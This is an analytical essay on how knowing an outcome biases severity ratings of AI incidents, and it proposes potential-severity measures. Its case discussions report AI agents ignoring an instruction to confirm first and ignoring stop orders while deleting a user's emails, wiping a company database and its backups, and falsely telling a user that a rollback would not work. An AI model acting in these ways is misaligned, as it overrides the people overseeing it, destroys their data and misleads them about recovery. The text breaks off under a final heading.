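# Outcome and hindsight bias in severity ratings of AI incidents

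## What severity coding is, and when a known outcome should change a rating

Severity coding means grading past events on a fixed scale of seriousness, using written reports. AI incidents that might be graded this way include a driverless car hitting someone, a chatbot giving dangerous advice, and a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own through a person's accounts and files) destroying data. The coder, who may be a person or a language model, usually knows how the event ended before choosing a grade, and often knows how much publicity it got. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that knowing an outcome changes how people judge what came before it, so the grades given to AI incidents may partly reflect luck and publicity. This seems most likely for viral outputs, which are chatbot replies that spread widely on social media or in the news, and for halted events, which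 are AI actions that a person, a safeguard or a technical limit stopped before their full effect.

A halted event from February 2026 shows the difficulty. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting her email anyway. In a post that drew close to 10 million views (Fortune, 2026), she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

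The event's actual severity, meaning how much harm it did, was not very high, because only one person, Yue, lost messages, and those numbered some hundreds. Its potential severity is how much harm it could credibly have done, judged from the facts up to the point where it stopped. That was a good deal higher, because the agent had ignored both the instruction to ask first and repeated orders to stop, and nothing in the record suggests it would have left the rest of the inbox alone.

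The word "credibly" in that definition limits which outcomes a coder should consider. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that, two months later, a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and the company was down for 30 hours. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to get to a computer and stop it. The case is a fair guide to what can happen when an agent can reach a company's records. Yue's agent, on the published facts, was working in her mailbox, so a coder should rate that incident by what the agent could have done there.

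### Who grades AI incidents, and for what

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of such events, built mostly from news stories and other published reports. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025). Human editors maintain it, and Paeth and colleagues report that its stated aim is to make similar incidents less likely. The OECD's monitor tracks similar events, with machine-written summaries and labels.

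Severity grades are often added separately to the incidents in a database. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to grade each incident in the AI Incident Database, based on its reports, in MIT's ten categories of harm. The grades in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and reflect impacts.

People want severity grades for different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance policies. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed government safety institutes, companies, civil society groups and academics, and found steady demand for information on which harms are becoming more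 frequent or more severe. They also warn that databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. An insurer pricing last year's losses needs actual severity, while an engineer deciding which fault to fix first needs something closer to potential severity, so a single column of grades will mislead one of them.

The outcome affects how an event is classified before anyone rates its severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. The monitor's machine-written rationale for the Yue case follows this rule and classes the case as an incident because the harm was real. If Yue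 had reached her computer before the first deletion, the agent's failure to follow her instruction would have counted as a hazard.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is giving a known result more weight than it deserves as evidence when judging an act or a risk. Hindsight bias is believing, after learning the result, that it was more predictable than it was.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias with vignette experiments, in which people judged the same short case with different endings. In one case, a physician goes ahead with heart surgery on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision more highly when the man lived than when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had already shown hindsight bias experimentally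 in 1975. He told people how a story ended and asked them what probability uninformed readers would give to that ending. Their answers were higher than the probabilities uninformed readers actually gave.

In the inbox case, a coder with hindsight bias reads that Yue got to the machine in time and comes to feel that she was always likely to. A coder with outcome bias may accept that there was a one in ten chance of losing everything and still give the incident a low severity rating because so little was lost.

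Baron and Hershey described two routes by which a known outcome can affect an evaluation, one direct and one through the judged probability of that outcome. The right remedy depends on which route carries more of the effect. If most of it runs through probability, a database could remove most of the distortion by giving its coders a fixed estimate of the odds. If most of it is direct, that estimate will not help much, and the database would instead need to withhold the outcome from coders (blinding), or give them the facts in steps and record a grade before revealing the outcome (staged disclosure).

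Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, set out to measure the two routes on a real decision, the International Olympic Committee's choice of London to host the 2012 Games. About two weeks after the closing ceremony, they surveyed members of the public online and got usable answers from 282 people, 123 in the United Kingdom and 159 in Germany. Respondents rated how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable the result had been, and how good the committee's decision was, all on four-point scales.

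People who thought the Games had gone well rated the decision more highly, with correlations of 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German one. When the researchers put perceived success and foreseeability into one model, each extra point of perceived success went with a decision rating about 0.6 of a point higher (0.60 in the British sample and 0.57 in the German). Each extra point of foreseeability added less, 0.15 and 0.23. The indirect effect, in which perceived success makes the outcome seem more foreseeable and this raises the decision rating, was 0.04 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The two effects therefore appeared to be independent.

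That is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because nobody manipulated how the Games went, and someone fond of the Olympics might rate everything about them highly. The researchers also had no forecasts from before the Games, so they could measure how foreseeable the result felt afterwards, but not how exaggerated that feeling was. They expected the answer to vary from case to case.

How much hindsight bias explains outcome bias seems to vary. In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues reanalyzed three data sets in which people read versions of a story with different endings. The stories were about a couple investing their life savings, a social worker deciding not to report a child's broken arm, and a gun control law. In all three, the ending had a large direct effect on the judged quality of the decision. Judged likelihood explained none of the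 ending's effect in the investment case and a small part of it in the gun law case. The poster is inconsistent about whether it explained any in the social worker case. They also cite a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan that found the opposite, with foreseeability explaining the effect of the outcome on judgments of negligence in a murder case. Negligence depends largely on what someone ought to have foreseen, so it would be odd if hindsight played no part there.

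None of these studies used AI incidents or people who code them, so their findings apply only tentatively here. Correcting a coder's probability estimates will probably leave much of the outcome's influence on severity ratings in place.

### Potential severity as a weighted sum

Potential severity can be written as an expected loss. List the credible endings of the event, give each a probability p and a loss L, and add up the products:

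potential severity = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

The probabilities must come from facts available before the ending. Actual severity is the L of the ending that occurred. Perset and Aranda similarly treat risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences.

An inbox case with invented numbers illustrates the two biases. Suppose losing a few hundred emails counts as 1 unit of severity, losing most of the inbox as 10, and permanently losing everything as 100. A careful reader, using only the facts from before the stop, gives these endings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Potential severity is then 0.6 + 3 + 10 = 13.6 units, while actual severity is 1. If the reader learns the ending and, with no new facts about the agent, changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, hindsight bias has cut potential severity almost in half, to 7.3. A reader with only outcome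 bias still estimates potential severity at 13.6 but rates the event as minor.

The facts before the ending include the agent's permissions, the ignored instruction, the failed commands from the phone, whether any backup existed, and how far the user was from the machine. Her reaching the machine is part of the ending. A coder who counts it among the earlier facts sets the probability of one outcome to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes the sum equal to actual severity.

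The formula's weakness is that nobody can look these probabilities up. Two sensible coders may differ by a factor of three on the chance that an agent would have carried on, so inter-coder agreement (how closely independent coders' grades match) may suffer. People in workplace safety have long accepted this drawback, at least when deciding what to investigate more closely. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004) tells employers to set the level of an investigation by the potential consequences and the likelihood of a repeat, not simply by the injury suffered this time.

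### When a harmless ending is evidence

Outcomes can be informative, and Baron and Hershey use cards to show when. Someone who doesn't know a deck's mix of red and black learns something about it by drawing a red card, but someone who knows it is an ordinary deck, and puts each card back after drawing, learns nothing.

The AI counterpart of the deck is a barrier, anything that stands between an event and harm, such as an approval step, a backup or a human check. Suppose a barrier of unknown reliability works once, and a coder must decide how much to change their estimate of its reliability. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a belief about an unknown success rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* successes and *b* failures, so each new success adds one to *a*. Beta(1,1) treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally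 likely. Beta(8,2) suits a coder who already has reason to think the barrier works about eight times in ten.

| Belief before the event | Expected reliability | After one success | Chance of failure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50, then 0.33 |
| Beta(8,2) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20, then 0.18 |

One success cuts the estimated chance of failure by a fraction of 1/(a + b + 1), which is a third in the first row and an eleventh in the second. If a failure would cause 100 units of damage, the expected loss falls from 50 to 33 or from 20 to 18. The 100 stays the same because the fact that a barrier held is no evidence of how much damage it prevented. A third is the most that a coder starting from Beta(1,1) can justify after one good ending, and most coders know something about approval steps and backups before they read the report, so they can usually justify less.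 Lowering a halted event's rating from "severe" to "negligible" because it ended well goes far beyond the reduction in either row.

Baron and Hershey note that this kind of learning helps with a series of similar decisions but not with a single one. By that reasoning, the potential severity of the past event stays the same, and raters use the revised reliability when they estimate the potential severity of the next one.

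A safeguard can fail even in an incident that ends well. Yue's repeated attempts to stop the agent remotely all failed, and only physical access worked. Even if those attempts count as a single failure, they lower the estimated probability that a remote stop works from 0.50 to 0.33, starting from a Beta(1,1) prior. A coder who concludes that human control works because a human stopped the agent is wrong about the remote stop, the control most users would try.

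How much a coder can learn from an outcome depends on what stopped the event. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) count it as near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They usually don't count a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard contained the event. They use this distinction to decide what enters the database, but it is useful for grading severity too. A built-in safeguard was there before the event, so it already lowers the probability of bad outcomes. It will also be there next time, so its success is a fair test of a lasting protection. The worker just happened to be nearby, which is little evidence about what would happen with the next robot, so a coder should hardly discount the event for it. Yue's case involves both a lasting protection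 and luck, since any owner can shut down a program at the machine, but being close enough to run to it was luck.

Later recovery is a different case, because the harm did occur and someone then undid part of it. When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the database of a user named Lemkin in July 2025, it told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). PocketOS also got its data back, two days later, according to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*. Recovery lowers actual severity because it reduces the lasting loss, though PocketOS's 30 hours of outage still count. Whether it lowers potential severity depends on whether the means of recovery existed at the moment of deletion. In Lemkin's case they evidently did, and a coder can fairly count them as a barrier. PocketOS's agent had deleted the backups too, so a coder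 would want to know how the company got its data back before treating the recovery as more than luck.

### The case for letting the outcome count

The best argument for letting an outcome change a rating is that outcomes can reveal facts the coder lacked, as Lemkin's rollback illustrates. Baron and Hershey accept this. In their experiments, using the outcome was a mistake only because the judges had been given everything the decision maker knew. When a judge knows little else, they think it is reasonable to suspect that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. Coders of AI incidents are much closer to this second situation. They work from news stories, and Paeth and colleagues regard uncertainty about cause, extent of harm, severity and technical details as unavoidable in such records. If a report omits what permissions an agent had, the fact that the agent wiped a database and the backups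 shows that it had permission to delete both.

I think the right response is to accept the argument and be strict about its scope, or rather about what it licenses.

 

The permissions belong in the list of facts because they make bad endings more likely for every event involving that agent, including those someone stopped. Once the coder has extracted the permissions, the bad ending itself adds nothing further to the rating.

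A second argument is that a database of harms should record only harm that occurred. *Whose Risks Count?*, a 2026 study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, excludes hazards and events without reported harm. This is the correct rule for a study of realised harm, because including what might have happened would distort the count. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 of MIT's severity ratings to study how concentrated AI harms are, and treats a rating of 0 as no recorded severity. A halted event with no recorded harm therefore adds nothing to the total. This is fine for describing harm, and would mislead only readers who took the total as a measure of danger.

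Consequences can also legitimately affect blame and punishment. Baron and Hershey accept that it generally makes sense to punish worse consequences more heavily, partly because the judge can seldom be sure what the actor knew, and the damage is a clue to how negligent the actor was.

A scale of actual severity measures the outcome, so a low grade for Yue's inbox is correct. If the scale is meant to measure potential severity or the quality of someone's conduct, the outcome should affect the rating only through what it shows about facts the coder lacked.

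Many questions don't specify whether the answer should take the outcome into account. Blank and colleagues noticed this in their own questionnaire. Three items were about how the Olympic committee had reached its decision, and a fourth asked whether the decision was good overall. Answers to the first three grouped together statistically, but answers to the fourth did not group with them, apparently because "decision" can mean either the process or the whole event, including its outcome. "Severity" has the same double meaning. If a form has one box marked "severity", coders have to guess which meaning is intended, and two coders who guess differently will disagree about a halted event even if neither is biased.

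## What AI incident databases ask coders to rate

Two coders can agree on every fact of an AI incident and still record different severities if they use different forms. On one form, coders rate a near-fatal accident the same as a fatal one, while on another they can record only harm that somebody reported.

### Harm and near harm on the same scale

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote two taxonomies, or sets of coding fields, for the AI Incident Database. According to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), CSET's guide to the second taxonomy, the first dates from 2021 and covers 100 incidents. The first includes a field for overall severity, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page introduces as an estimate of the "harm caused", although the field's grades cover more than actual severity.

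| Grade | What qualifies | Does near harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | No |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | Yes |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on finances, property, civil liberties or other interests | Yes |
| Severe | A small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption on at least a regional or national scale | Yes |
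| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption on a national or global scale | Yes |

The Severe category includes both a car that kills a pedestrian and one that almost does. This suits halted events, since coders can rate them by what nearly happened. But the wording doesn't specify how close an event must come to causing harm, and there is no rule for rating an event that caused minor harm and almost caused much more.

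A second field, "Harm nearly missed?", helps to separate actual harm from near misses. Coders marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. The severity grades for the 15 near misses describe harm that didn't happen, but readers can't tell whether the grades for the 44 unclear incidents describe harm that occurred.

Coders did not always follow the scale's wording, which puts fatal incidents in the top two grades, Severe and Critical. Of 100 incidents, they graded 46 Negligible, 19 Minor, 12 Moderate and 6 Severe, and marked 16 as unclear, which leaves one unaccounted for. They recorded deaths in eight incidents. Even if the missing incident was graded Critical, only seven incidents were in the top two grades, so at least one fatal incident was graded lower than the wording requires or not graded at all.

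### Labels for how close the harm came

In CSET's second taxonomy, coders record how close an incident came to harm. An incident is a harm event if harm definitely occurred, and a harm issue if harm did not occur but reasonably could have. A harm issue is a near miss if only "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention" prevented the harm.

Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If nobody is around, it is a harm issue but not a near miss. The car makes the same mistake in all three cases. The pedestrian's jump is part of the outcome, so the first two cases have about the same potential severity. In the third, the crossing was empty before the car ran the light, so that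 should lower the potential severity of that one run, even though the car is no safer.

On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, coders record whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent or was possible but not imminent, and then count the people killed and injured. A lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. Coders don't grade overall severity, which Hoffmann and Frase left to a later version, along with how widely a harm spreads. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024 after nearly 300 incidents. Without a severity grade, coders record a near miss that could have killed one person the same way as one that could have killed a hundred, as imminent harm with no deaths or injuries.

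Those levels apply only to tangible harm, meaning injury, financial loss or physical damage. Most complaints about chatbot replies concern intangible harm, such as hate speech, misinformation or discrimination. CSET chose not to separate intangible harm that occurred from intangible harm that might have, because the distinction is less clear and news reports seldom give enough detail to make it. Coders can use the taxonomy to record that a viral output involved detrimental content, but not how bad it was.

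The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which did harm, from hazards, which could have. Perset and Aranda propose two higher grades for incidents (serious incident and disaster) and one for hazards (serious hazard). A narrowly avoided disaster can therefore rank no higher than a serious hazard.

The OECD's monitor labels each event as an incident or a hazard. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each news article about an event has a label, and the event takes the most common one. If two articles out of three describe a hazard, the event is a hazard, even if it started out as an incident. If an agent deleted a few files before someone stopped it, the label could therefore depend on whether journalists wrote more about the loss or the danger. An agent that nearly deleted one email and an agent that nearly wiped a company's records would both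 be labelled hazards. A language model fills in severity as a separate field.

### Grades for reported harm

MIT's AI Incident Tracker comes closest to rating only actual severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists the tracker's original ten categories. Five are material: bodily injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to privacy, rights or democracy.

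The current version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has thirteen harm categories, with psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse added. Each category has five severity levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Mylius cautions that a 3 in one category is not meant to equal a 3 in another.

The criteria concern the harm an incident caused. In the version Mylius described, the language model that assigned the grades received only a list of reported harms, which would leave out a disaster that could have happened but didn't.

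The lowest grade, 1 or "negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A 1 for financial loss can mean that someone lost a few dollars, that no money was involved, or that a company narrowly avoided ruin. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyzed the tracker's export of June 10, 2026, which still had the ten original categories, and found that 1,166 of 1,498 incidents (78%) had a 1 for direct financial harm and ten had a 5. The export also contains some zeros, so an incident without harm may appear as either 0 or 1.

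That export has three grades per category. The direct grade covers harm tied immediately to the incident, and the indirect grade covers secondary harm. The third, inferred severity, is an additional assessment drawn from the incident information. It seems to be where potential severity would go, though "inferred" could also mean harm that probably occurred but went unreported.

The figures give some indirect support for this second reading. The study's index is higher when more of a category's grades are near the top of the scale. For financial harm, it rises from 0.306 for direct severity to 0.368 for inferred severity, but for physical harm it barely changes, from 0.273 to 0.277. If the inferred grades reflected what could have happened, near-collisions and other close calls should have raised the physical harm figure much more. A published definition of "inferred" would be better evidence.

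### Doubt about what happened

Some coding schemes record uncertain harm, but mostly when it is unclear what happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. An incident qualified if a minor plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible worst-case risk of it. Coders chose categories of harm and a main cause of failure, but did not grade severity. When the reports did not confirm that harm had fully occurred, coders added a yes-or-no worst-case flag.

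The flag is a sensible way to mark a gap in the reports. It fits halted events less well, because those reports often make clear that the worst did not happen. It also has no levels, so a possible bruise and a possible death get the same flag. The study's statistics count harm categories, harm types and failure modes, so the flag does not affect its results.

Two coders independently annotated a random sample of 150 incidents, 11.3% of the total, before discussing disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm category and 0.67 for failure mode, and Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for the worst-case flag. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues treat the worst-case flag as indicative.

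The study's worked examples show that the outcome of an incident can change even its category of harm. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study classifies this under Autonomy, as a loss of rights and freedoms, because he suffered no bodily injury. If an officer had fired, the same false alarm would presumably have gone under Physical & Health. Yet the study also lists under Physical & Health a Waymo robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus and endangered children, with no mention of an injury, so it seems to have classified that case by the danger rather than the outcome.

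*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains why some facts about an incident remain uncertain. Outsiders cannot get some of them, and others are permanently lost, for example because nobody kept the logs. The database's editors conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. Their core editing rules do not deal with this uncertainty explicitly, and they leave it to the taxonomies. In one of these, Goals, Methods, and Failures, annotators mark each finding as "known" or "potential" and record their reasoning and the passages they relied on. Someone with better information can then upgrade or downgrade the entry.

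That taxonomy covers the causes of failures, but its method would also work for severity. A coder could enter a known loss of 300 emails and a potential loss of 900 until better reports arrive. "Potential" here means that the coder is unsure how many emails were actually lost, so potential severity would still need a separate field. Coders would have to judge how much an agent would have deleted if nobody had stopped it, even if they had all the facts of the case.

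### One stopped agent, several records

The coding of the Summer Yue inbox incident depends heavily on which form is used. The table compares the real event with a hypothetical one in which she reached the computer before the first deletion. Only the OECD label for the real event is a published coding. The other entries come from applying each scheme's wording to the case.

| Field | Hundreds of emails deleted | Stopped before the first deletion |
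|---|---|---|
| CSET, first taxonomy: overall severity | Negligible, Minor or Moderate | Minor or Moderate |
| CSET, first taxonomy: harm nearly missed? | Harm caused | Near miss |
| CSET, second taxonomy: tangible harm | Probably none | Probably none |
| OECD monitor: label | Incident | Hazard |
| MIT tracker: direct severity | Low for property, Negligible elsewhere | Negligible throughout |

In the first row, the version that did less harm could get the higher grade. A coder who grades the harm caused by the real event may well choose Negligible if the emails were easy to restore. The harmless version has no harm to grade, so the coder has to grade what nearly happened instead, and losing a whole inbox is at least Minor.

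CSET's second taxonomy probably would not capture the event at all, because lost emails are not an injury, a financial loss or physical damage. It would capture the PocketOS deletion if the 30-hour outage cost the company money. None of the fields in the table covers the ignored instruction and the failed remote commands that made Yue's case alarming.

### Design effects and coder bias

MIT's tracker measures harm done, so a low grade there for the incident involving Yue's inbox does not indicate outcome bias. The form is designed to base the grade on the outcome, so training coders to resist bias would not change the grade.

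In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten cases to test criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. In one case, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The case scored 2 to 3 out of 5 for realized harm, but would have scored 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the vulnerability.

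In the framework's criteria, the severity question comes right after the question of whether harm has occurred, and only a severity rating of 4 or 5 passes. Moltbook failed that step. It met a separate near-miss criterion, but near misses lead to an "alert", one step below "escalate". A few kinds of event can skip the harm test, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over a system.

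The laws they examined depend even more on outcomes. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident requires actual harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. By their reading, stolen model weights count as a critical safety incident in California only after death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that clearly applies without confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Regulators may have good reasons to want a threshold that is easy to check, but a count of reports filed under such rules is a poor measure of near misses.

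Separating coder bias from the effects of a scale's design takes a comparison. Suppose half of a group of coders read that the self-driving car injured the pedestrian, and the other half read that the pedestrian jumped clear, with the same facts about the car and the street. On a scale of actual severity, the two halves should give different grades, so a difference isn't evidence of bias. On CSET's first scale, "injured" and "nearly injured" are both Moderate, so the grades should match, and any difference would probably come from the coders. On a form with a single box marked "severity", a difference could come from either the design or the coders.

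The existing databases do not allow this comparison, because everyone who coded a given incident read about the same ending.

### What agreement figures can show

Published agreement figures do not fill that gap. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means they always agree.

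In an invented example, two coders rate the potential severity of ten incidents that all deserve a 4. Five ended badly, and in the other five somebody stopped the system in time. The coders share the same outcome bias, so both give a 4 to each incident that ended badly and a 2 to each one that was stopped. They agree on all ten, and chance alone would produce agreement on half. Kappa is therefore (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, even though both coders rated every stopped incident two grades too low.

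A low kappa isn't evidence of bias either, since careful coders can differ over how likely an agent was to carry on. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If both coders in the child study put the worst-case flag on half of the incidents, a kappa of 0.58 means they agreed on 79% of them. If both flagged a tenth, the same kappa means they agreed on 92%. On 150 incidents, they would disagree on about 31 in the first case and about 11 in the second. Because of this, and because the two figures are different statistics on different kinds of question, the gap between 0.58 for the flag and 0.73 for harm category is only weak evidence that worst cases are harder to code.

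High agreement shows that coders understand a form in the same way, which any useful scale needs. Two CSET coders classified each incident independently and others reviewed the results, which should catch slips and personal quirks. The database's editors report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between coders but did not remove it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experience. A tendency that nearly all coders share would not show up as variation between them.

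The same limit applies to comparisons of a language model's ratings with people's. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts, and says an article is forthcoming. However, its page *How is AI harming us?* still lists a systematic validation study as unfinished. If the people in these comparisons knew how each incident ended, a model that shared their outcome bias would agree with them more closely than one that didn't. Detecting a shared bias requires judges who have read different endings to the same event, or no ending.

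## Experiments on judging the same act with different endings

Vignette experiments provide comparable groups of judges, which incident databases lack. The experimenter randomly assigns people to versions of a case that differ only in the ending, so the groups should be about equally strict and well informed. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the ending caused the difference. If the text also gives readers everything the person in the story knew, the difference measures outcome bias.

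Some experimenters show each person one ending, and others have each person judge the same case with both endings. A few add a group that reads no ending, which is the only way to tell whether a good ending raises ratings or a bad one lowers them. Participants in the experiments below judged probabilities, decisions, blame and risk. None of them coded an AI incident or graded potential severity, so any conclusions about severity coding are inferences.

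### How likely the ending seemed

The experiments in Fischhoff's 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), included a group that was not told the ending. Students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events. One passage described the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal and came with four possible endings. One group read only this material. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as fact, so three of the four groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending.

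Students who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students who wrongly believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people who had read an ending rated it likelier than people who had not. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% thought the ending had been inevitable and gave it a 100% chance.

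On average, reading an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it (its probability divided by the probability of everything else). In the invented inbox case, a careful reader gave the mildest ending, a few hundred lost emails, a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling those odds raises the probability to 0.75. If the probabilities of the two worse endings fall in proportion, to about 0.19 and 0.06, potential severity falls from 13.6 units to 8.9. The real drop would probably be smaller, because endings that already seemed likely gained less in Fischhoff's data, and none of his endings started above 44%.

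The ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. One sentence in the Gurkha passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told of a British victory rated that sentence's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. A coder who knows that someone stopped an agent in time might similarly give too much weight to whatever made the stop possible.

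Some of this shift is reasonable. If the Gurkhas won, they were probably stronger than they looked, and nobody knows the right probability for a war that happened once. Fischhoff's second experiment addressed this by telling 80 students how each event ended and asking them to answer as they would have without knowing. They overestimated what they would have known. A coder who grades potential severity after reading the whole report has much the same task.

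*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, repeated that second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists Chen's successful replication and two failed ones, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, who conclude that the original experiment replicates poorly. Both failed replications also examined symptoms of depression, so they may come from related projects. Chen's effect of 0.60 in 890 people is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would be unwise to assume that Fischhoff's 10.8 points applies to every reader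 and text.

### The bypass operation, in 1988 and 2023

Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the decision itself. Their best-known case is a man's decision to have a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They chose that figure after a pilot study so that the decision would look difficult. If successful, the operation would end the man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. In their first experiment, 20 students rated this and other medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Each student saw every case with both endings, spaced as far apart in the questionnaire as possible.

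In seven pairs of cases that differed only in success or failure, students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of comparisons, the failed one higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. The effect did not appear in every pair. In one, a physician ordered a worthless test and then treated the patient regardless of the result, and students rated the choice of test about the same whether or not the treatment worked.

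Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In their fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey tested whether students had relied on the outcome because they had little else to go on. They gave 111 students, who each saw one ending, a good reason to judge the decision with the worse outcome more favorably. In the scenario, another student picks a deck of cards for both players, and a red card wins each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck are red, and the mix in the other is unknown. In one condition, the student draws from the unknown deck first and then switches. Switching is a mistake after a win, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck is mostly red,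 but it is sensible after a loss. The loser has therefore made the better decision. Yet 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the winner choose for them, and one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and twelve less.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision.

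| Who decided | 1988: success, failure | 1988 effect (*d*) | 2023: success, failure | 2023 effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85, −0.05 | 0.53 | 1.81, 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.00, 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.76, 0.90 | 0.77 |

Aiyer and colleagues also asked everyone whether the outcome should count. Only 44 people answered that it definitely or probably should not, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a difference of *d* = 0.64. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The result is good evidence that people can show the bias while rejecting it, but it doesn't show whether rejecting it reduces the bias.

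Most of the sample thought the outcome should count, with an average answer above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". So when these people marked down a failed operation, many were applying a standard they accepted. AI incident coders may hold the same view unless their instructions rule it out. Clear instructions might remove the part of the effect that comes from this view, though the ratings from the 44 people who disagreed with it suggest that some would remain.

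### Why the 1988 effects were smaller

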